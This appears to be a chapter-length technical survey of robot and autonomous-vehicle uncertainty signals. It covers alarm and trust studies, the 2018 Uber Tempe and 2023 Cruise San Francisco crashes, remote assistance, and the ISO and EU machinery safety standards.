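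A low rate isn't necessarily good either. The INSIGHT trigger trained on weak labels rarely interrupted a success, but it missed most of the steps that needed help. To compare two methods, an engineer would have to run both with the same policy, tasks and people, and record how long each person was busy and which failures still happened. The engineer could then assign a loss to each minute of help and each failure, such as a broken glass, and choose the method with the lower total loss.

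## Studies of how people respond to robot confidence and alarms

Handover experiments usually assume that people respond well once the robot asks for help. But a person at the counter has to notice the alarm, understand what it refers to, believe it and still have time to act. If each step succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have, the handover works only 66% of the time, even with a perfectly calibrated signal. This caps r, the fraction of breakages prevented, at 0.66 in the earlier intervention rule and raises the risk at which the robot should ask from 5% to 7.6%.

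Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, describe a disconnect between the mathematics of uncertainty in automated vehicles and the uncertainty people experience. Louder or brighter alerts won't necessarily close this gap. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase of reaction times* reports four experiments with audiovisual alerts. People rarely missed an alert, but they sometimes took longer to respond to more conspicuous ones.

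### Showing people the robot's self-assessment

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants lost 5 bonus points for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move.

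In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence, for example "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The robot chose one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", by simulating the task 100 times and comparing the good results with the bad ones, weighting each by its size. "Good" therefore didn't stand for a particular probability of success. Some participants got randomly chosen labels.

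Teams failed significantly less often with accurate labels than with none. The paper gives an effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but its test statistic and sample of 904 tasks imply about 0.15. The test treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several. Participants aborted more often when they saw a label, so some of the avoided failures were tasks they gave up on. Pairing people with a robot that drove well, instead of one that moved at random half the time, had a larger effect than the labels (V = 0.35).

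To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues used

(robot moves − human moves) / (robot moves + human moves),

which is 0.5 if the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10. People did more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" than after the other labels. They also tended to follow the labels when these were random. A display can therefore pass a robot's miscalibration on to the person, which is a concern because the models in *EmbodiedMonitor* were generally overconfident.

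Accurate labels changed who drove, but they didn't significantly raise people's ratings of the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), by the same researchers, reports increased trust, so the evidence on trust is mixed, and neither result independently replicates the other. *When To Seek Help* (2024) found that people who rated their trust one point higher rated their reliance 0.63 points higher. Both ratings came from surveys, though. An engineer who wants to know whether people rely on a robot appropriately would learn more by recording when people take over.

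A forecast made before a task can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir had a robot compare its position with its predictions every second and make a new forecast only when they didn't match. The comparison took 3 milliseconds, but a new forecast took 46 seconds on average. That delay is workable for a ground robot that can stop and wait, but too long for a robot arm when a glass is slipping from its grip. The researchers showed the updated confidence to a supervisor only in a small demonstration, so we don't know how much it helps.

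### Numbers, labels and descriptions

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates with descriptions of failures. The researchers analysed responses from 101 people online, who judged robot arms on 16 tasks, mostly kitchen chores, and then watched a video of each attempt. Before each video, participants saw some combination of the four kinds of information in the table, or none. The "estimates" were measured results, so they were probably more accurate than a robot's own estimates would be.

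| Information | Example | Found it useful | Comfort with the robot | Predictions of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 20% | 79% | higher when the rate was high | more accurate |
| Success rate on a similar task | 80% | 84% | higher when the rate was high | no significant change |
| Most likely failure | may pick up the wrong object | 63% | no increase | no significant change |
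| Past failure on a similar task | grasped the can, then stopped | 71% | no increase | no significant change |

With the estimated success rate, people predicted 61.9% of outcomes correctly. Always predicting success should have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. However, the researchers inferred these predictions from how far participants agreed that they were confident of the robot's success. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. When participants were most confident, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%, so some of them may have read the number too optimistically.

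The failure descriptions are probably more useful than the table shows. A success rate gives the person p, but a description such as "may drop the glass" helps them judge the loss L and where to put their hands. The participants couldn't intervene, so the experiment couldn't measure this benefit. In a follow-up with 14 people and a real robot arm, one person worried about a soup can falling on a ceramic floor. The descriptions left out why the robot failed, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help.

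Participants in this study couldn't take over the robot, but Conlon's could, so comparing the two studies can't show whether a number or a label works better. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend giving users both past results and estimates, with descriptions of failures. For the glass, the display might read "fails about 1 time in 5, usually by dropping the glass". An engineer would still need to test whether people respond sensibly to that display.

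### False alarms and misses

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means continuing other work while it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance. After a week of them, the person chopping vegetables at the counter may keep chopping when the alarm sounds. Missed failures mainly weaken reliance. After one, the person may keep looking up to check the robot, so the monitor saves them little work.

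False alarms and misses can both lower trust. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) used this to produce different levels of trust, by making four of eight takeover events either false alarms or misses. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the automation's reliability and a person's general readiness to trust both predicted final trust.

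*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes frequent false alarms to fail-safe design, in which engineers set thresholds low so that the system misses as little as possible. People then respond to alarms more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Earlier alarms make this worse because the danger may disappear before it arrives, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out. People may therefore be less inclined to believe an alarm that gives them more time to respond.

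In laboratory tasks, many people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, responding to about 60% of alarms if 60% are true. Others respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none. In one experiment, the proportion of people who responded to nearly all alarms rose from 8% to 90% as the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%. People were much more likely to ignore nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were true.

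The monitor in the earlier example caught 18 failures, and 27% of its alarms were true. A person who couldn't tell which alarms were true and responded to 27% of them would stop only about 5 of those failures. Given the losses used earlier for a broken glass and a question, they would do better to respond to every alarm.

### Graded alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a problem is instead of being only on or off. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. The alarms could improve performance on both tasks without necessarily requiring more attention. But the experiment had only four participants, and the advantage over a single alarm appeared only under high workload.

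A later experiment gave 60 people two jobs in a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies and repairing faulty containers. Some had a single red alarm for faulty containers. Others had a graded system, with an amber warning for possible faults and a red alarm for likely ones. People with the graded system trusted it more (partial η² = 0.16, a large effect by the usual convention) and did better on both jobs. Letting people check the underlying data improved their repair decisions with either system, but hurt their ordering only with the single alarm.

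Another experiment with 60 students makes the advantage less clear. It compared four systems with the same underlying accuracy, in a plant where 30% of containers were faulty. The last column shows the share of alerts that would be true if only 2% were faulty.

| System | True alerts, 30% faulty | True alerts, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient single alarm | 43% | 3% |
| Two levels of alert | 29%, 88% | 2%, 26% |
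| Three levels of alert | 18%, 50%, 88% | 1%, 5%, 26% |
| Strict single alarm | 69% | 10% |

People told good containers from faulty ones better with three levels or the strict alarm than with the lenient alarm, but two levels did not help. The strict alarm also led to the fewest missed faults, even though it sounds less often. Given the stated accuracy, the lenient alarm should sound for about 97% of faulty containers and the strict one for about 74%. If people match their responses to the share of alarms that are true, they repair 0.97 × 0.43 = 42% of faulty containers with the lenient alarm and 0.74 × 0.69 = 51% with the strict one, because the higher response rate more than offsets the missing alarms.

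Grading alerts hasn't helped in every study. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) varied the number of alert levels for student pilots watching for conflicts with other aircraft, and more levels brought no benefit. The levels reflected the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency than to likelihood. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites a simulator study in which distracted drivers responded better to warnings graded by urgency than to a single warning, and trusted the graded warnings more. The type of grading alone therefore doesn't explain why the pilots didn't benefit.

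Raising the threshold of a single alarm seems a good first step if people can't check each alert and are ignoring many of them. It isn't suitable for a force limit that stops the arm automatically, because false alarms don't make the brakes less likely to respond. An amber warning level makes more sense when the person can easily check an alert, for instance by glancing at the gripper.

### Time, workload and several robots

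In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. When it got stuck, they could place a waypoint on a map to guide it. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed thresholds, and one with alerts from a learned model.

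The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The learned model also used predictions of how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The second prediction plays much the same role as r in the rule for intervening.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
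|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep watching the robot. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the objects. Trust didn't differ significantly, so here too it was a poor measure of how well the team worked.

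The difference in recovery time could be due to chance (p = 0.056). These times include noticing the alert, choosing a waypoint and waiting for the robot to start moving again, so they are longer than the time a person needs only to take the controls. The fixed rules also triggered an alert only after 10 to 12 seconds, so the robot had typically been in trouble for about 25 seconds by the time it recovered. That delay may be acceptable for a robot stuck in a passage. But at the counter, ReAP's alarms came about two seconds before a failure began, so the robot would usually have to respond by itself.

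Supervising several robots leaves less time for each. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues designed an experiment that varies both the alerts and the number of robots, because earlier researchers hadn't examined how alerts change the way people monitor. By a rough estimate from Jiang's figures, recoveries took about 118 seconds, or 20%, of each ten-minute session with learned alerts, and 40% with fixed thresholds. If each recovery occupied the person fully, two robots with fixed thresholds would keep them busy 80% of the time, and they couldn't keep up with a third. With three robots and learned alerts, at least one other robot would already need help at about 36% of alerts, assuming the robots got stuck independently. The person doesn't have to watch every second of a recovery, but they also need time to switch to another robot and work out its problem.

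### Students, simulators and rare failures

The laboratory alarm studies needed frequent faults to collect enough responses in a short session. If only 2% of containers were faulty, many people would stop responding even to the highest alert level, and the ranking of the four systems might also change. The experiments therefore support the general finding that people respond less to alarms they have learned to doubt, but not a particular threshold for a kitchen robot.

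The stakes were also low. Students lost 5 euro cents for a wrong decision about a container, and Conlon's participants lost a few bonus points for a crater. Someone whose hand is near the gripper may respond to much weaker evidence, or refuse to use the robot. The Spot study used a real robot, but its participants were mostly novices recruited through a university and a research institution.

Experience affects the quality of help as well as its speed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that experts and novices placed waypoints at different distances from the robot. Jiang and colleagues used that study's data to simulate operators who always responded immediately. After a fixed-threshold alert, the robot took 71 seconds to recover with expert-like help and 101 seconds with novice-like help. With learned alerts, it took 29 and 41 seconds. Trained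 operators might therefore do better than the people in these studies, but they would also have experienced months of false alarms, which a ten-minute session can't reproduce.

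## Records from deployed systems and the safety standards they must meet

Outside the laboratory, a supervisor can go months without seeing a serious failure. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator had been in the job for nine months and was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later published a timeline of what the software had computed.

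### Tempe, 2018

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | not moving, or along the next lane | none |
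| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm, gentle slowing planned |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and usually predicted that it would stay where it was. When the classification stayed the same briefly, the software predicted typical behaviour for that class, which for vehicles and bicycles usually meant following their lane. Neither method predicted that she would cross the road, although her successive positions showed that she was crossing it.

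Better calibration of the classifier would probably not have saved the pedestrian in the Uber crash. Even if the classifier had given perfectly calibrated probabilities of 50% vehicle and 50% bicycle, the car would have predicted that she would follow the lane. The car needed a signal for whether anything would be in its lane within the next few seconds. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's position history when its class changes and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

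The software's response was also at fault. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for one second. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of impact.

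The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph under the old jerk limit of 5 m/s³, or to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. Both reductions are rough estimates that ignore brake delay. Uber also removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false hard braking, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

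Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. But the operator had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and the software gave no alert when it began suppressing the brakes. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human response to help. Uber had cameras that could have revealed her inattention but rarely checked the footage, and a few months earlier it had stopped putting a second operator in the car.

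The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have braked without the safety operator. Uber had switched it off because its radar and the radar in Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and included the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

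| Source | Information available | How the car used it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detector | an inaccurate track, with only her raised leg visible to the relevant lidars | side impact, so pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
| Map | a mislabelled edge of the outermost lane | not yet in an acceptable place to stop |
| Side camera | her feet and lower legs, from the impact to the final stop | a brief detection, with no response |
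| Wheel sensors | one rear wheel out of step with the others | degraded vehicle, so stop |
| Remote staff | video and sound of the impact | no input before the car moved |

The detector treated pedestrians and unidentified objects alike, so Exponent concluded that trouble classifying the pedestrian didn't contribute to the second movement. The system misjudged where she was. A map error made this worse, because the car didn't recognize that it was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over.

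A signal from the wheel sensors eventually triggered the stop, although it was meant to detect problems with the vehicle. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the investigation and notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. Remote staff had the most useful information, but when they connected, within five seconds of the impact, they saw that the car was already pulling over without their input.

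A calibrated probability could have helped here, but only if the car had used a different rule to act on it. Suppose the detector had reported a 99% chance of a side impact and a 1% chance that someone was under the car. If driving off with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still whenever that chance is above 0.1%. Reporting only the most likely type of collision left out the most important possibility, that someone was under the car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have stayed still until remote staff overrode the stop. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that, with its updated software, the car would have remained stationary.

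The pullover was meant to achieve what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk needn't be minimal. A car stopped at the kerb with a person beneath it could therefore meet the definition.

The robotaxi might have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first collision, but its own figures suggest otherwise. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the robotaxi needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, so a computer programmed to brake for a collision in the next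 lane should have had time to stop. A human driver would probably still have hit her, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

### What remote assistance can and can't do

Robotaxi companies still use remote staff, mostly to answer queries that cars send when it is unclear how to proceed. When US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work in early 2026, none disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, said it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

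Those numbers put an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. If each request took an agent one minute, 70 agents could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car if all the cars were on the road. The actual rate could be far lower, and the figures don't include how many requests were urgent or how often the advice was right.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so half of all messages take longer. A round trip to a US centre therefore takes about 300 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to think. That is six times as long as the Cruise car stood still. Remote advice can work only if the car waits safely for it.

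Waymo's remote assistance workers advise the car but don't drive it, and only a special US team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim. Human advice can also be wrong, so it needs checking just as the car's own signals do.

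### Why takeover counts mislead

When a test driver sits in the car, companies can count how often the driver takes control. This rate depends on the driver as well as the software, so fewer takeovers per mile don't necessarily mean the software is safer. An inattentive driver may rarely take over until something goes wrong, and a cautious driver would take over more often with the same software. On the Tempe trip, the operator took over 19 minutes before the crash, after an alert that the software was disengaging, and didn't take over again until 0.02 seconds before impact.

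The reasons for takeovers also vary. Uber's drivers could label one "critical", for a potential hazard, or "autonomy", usually for odd behaviour that wasn't dangerous. Other takeovers were planned handovers at the edge of the mapped area. A company can lower its number of takeovers by choosing easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene. A takeover doesn't always improve the outcome. In one earlier Uber incident, a driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

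Crash counts have similar problems. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. That total is weak evidence of how the software would handle a person crossing a dark road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to pedestrian safety or the cars' behaviour after collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), 1,113 of these involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused injuries. So 0.4% of the recorded conflicts led to contact, but this percentage depends on what Cruise counted as a conflict. If Cruise had included more encounters at a comfortable distance, the percentage would have fallen without any change in safety.

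Outsiders also depend on what companies tell them. The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise played or tried to play a video of it at meetings with officials. Cruise didn't point out the dragging in its initial briefings to regulators, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it in the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before those meetings.

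### Replaying what would have happened

To estimate whether the software would have coped without a takeover, developers can simulate the rest of the event:

1. Load the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the car up to the takeover.
2. Remove the driver's inputs and let the driving software continue.
3. Let other road users either repeat their recorded movements or respond to the simulated car.
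4. Record whether a collision follows, at what speed and with whom.
5. Repeat with small changes in timing and movement, to see how far the result depends on them.

This distinguishes a takeover that prevented a serious crash from one that only interrupted a safe manoeuvre. The third step is the hardest because a pedestrian who stepped back when the driver braked might have kept walking if the car hadn't slowed. Replaying her recorded movement can therefore make the software look safer than it was. Modelling her response avoids that problem but requires assumptions about how she would have reacted.

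Engineers can use the same method after a crash to test a different safeguard. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking switched on. In 17 of them, braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the simulated car hit her at less than 10 mph.

That doesn't mean the brakes had an 85% chance of saving her, because the 20 variations weren't a random sample of how she might have walked. Volvo also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian moving in a straight line at constant speed. In a separate test on a closed track, the same model of Volvo either avoided a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it, which supports the result.

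Uber replayed the crash with software from six months later. In the replay, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This is weaker evidence about safety in general, because Uber had changed the software in response to this crash. A fairer test would use hazards the developers hadn't seen.

Simulation is still necessary for rare failures. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that the same defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the one collision that happened can't establish which end of the range is more accurate.

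### What machinery standards require

Machinery standards, which apply to many robots but not to cars, are meant to address rare harms before they happen. Pagliarani and colleagues note that harm here means physical injury or damage to health. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, the probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm.

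The standard also sets an order for reducing the risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by using a lighter arm. Guards and protective functions come next, and warnings and instructions last. Warning the person at the counter to watch the gripper therefore can't replace a force limit that an engineer could reasonably build in.

When protection depends on a control system, ISO 13849 specifies how reliable it has to be. A safety function might be "stop the arm when the force exceeds the limit". The designer asks whether the injury could be serious, whether exposure is frequent, and whether the person could avoid it. The answers give a required performance level from a to e:

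| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one, on average, in |
|---|---|---|
| a | below 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | below 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | below 0.000003 | about 333,000 hours |
| d | below 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | below 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

Suppose the arm could permanently injure the hand of someone who works beside it all day. The standard's risk graph gives level d if the arm moves slowly enough for the person to pull away, and level e if they couldn't get out of the way. The number isn't enough on its own, because the standard also has requirements for the system's structure, fault detection and software development.

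A dangerous failure here is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when needed, such as a force sensor stuck at 5 newtons. It doesn't have to injure anyone, since the arm might never press too hard while the sensor is broken. Level d therefore describes how reliable the safety function is over time, whereas a policy's confidence of 0.999999 applies to a single attempt, and usually to finishing the task.

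Engineers also can't directly compare a detector's error probability per check with a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a learned detector checks for a hand ten times a second and has a one in a million chance of a dangerous error at each check. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it would average 0.036 dangerous errors an hour, which is 36,000 times the upper limit for level d. Errors in successive images often have the same cause, so the number of separate incidents could be much smaller, but someone would have to measure that.

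Testing alone can't easily establish such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours, an engineer would need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot running continuously. For conventional safety systems, engineers can combine known failure rates for components with an analysis of how the system detects and tolerates faults. They have no comparable failure rates for the ways a neural network can misread a scene.

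Reliable components also don't guarantee that a system is suited to its task. The driving software in the Tempe car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Both cars did harm while operating as built. Koopman describes such problems as functional insufficiencies, and a failure rate for broken parts doesn't include them.

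### Learned safety functions and humanoids

ISO 10218:2025 applies these principles to industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers its installation with tools, guards and other equipment. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d, with a structure that keeps the safety function working after any single fault. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly. A manufacturer can still use a learned policy to choose movements, as long as suitable safety functions limit those movements.

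The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. A neural network doesn't trigger this requirement if it only decides how to grasp the glass and a conventional controller enforces the force limit, because the network then isn't performing the safety function. It is debatable whether the wording covers a learned detector that stops changing before it goes on sale.

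Technical standards for learned safety functions are less mature. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety-related functions. It describes properties, risks and methods, but doesn't set requirements that a manufacturer can certify against. Until such requirements exist, the more defensible design is to let learned signals trigger extra caution while a conventional safety function enforces the final limit.

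That design is harder to apply to humanoids. A fixed arm can usually brake and hold its position when the power goes off, but a humanoid may fall on someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a "minimum-risk transition" suited to the task when an immediate stop would be dangerous. A humanoid might have to put down its load and sit before switching off, so its balance control would have to keep working during the emergency. In 2025, ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.
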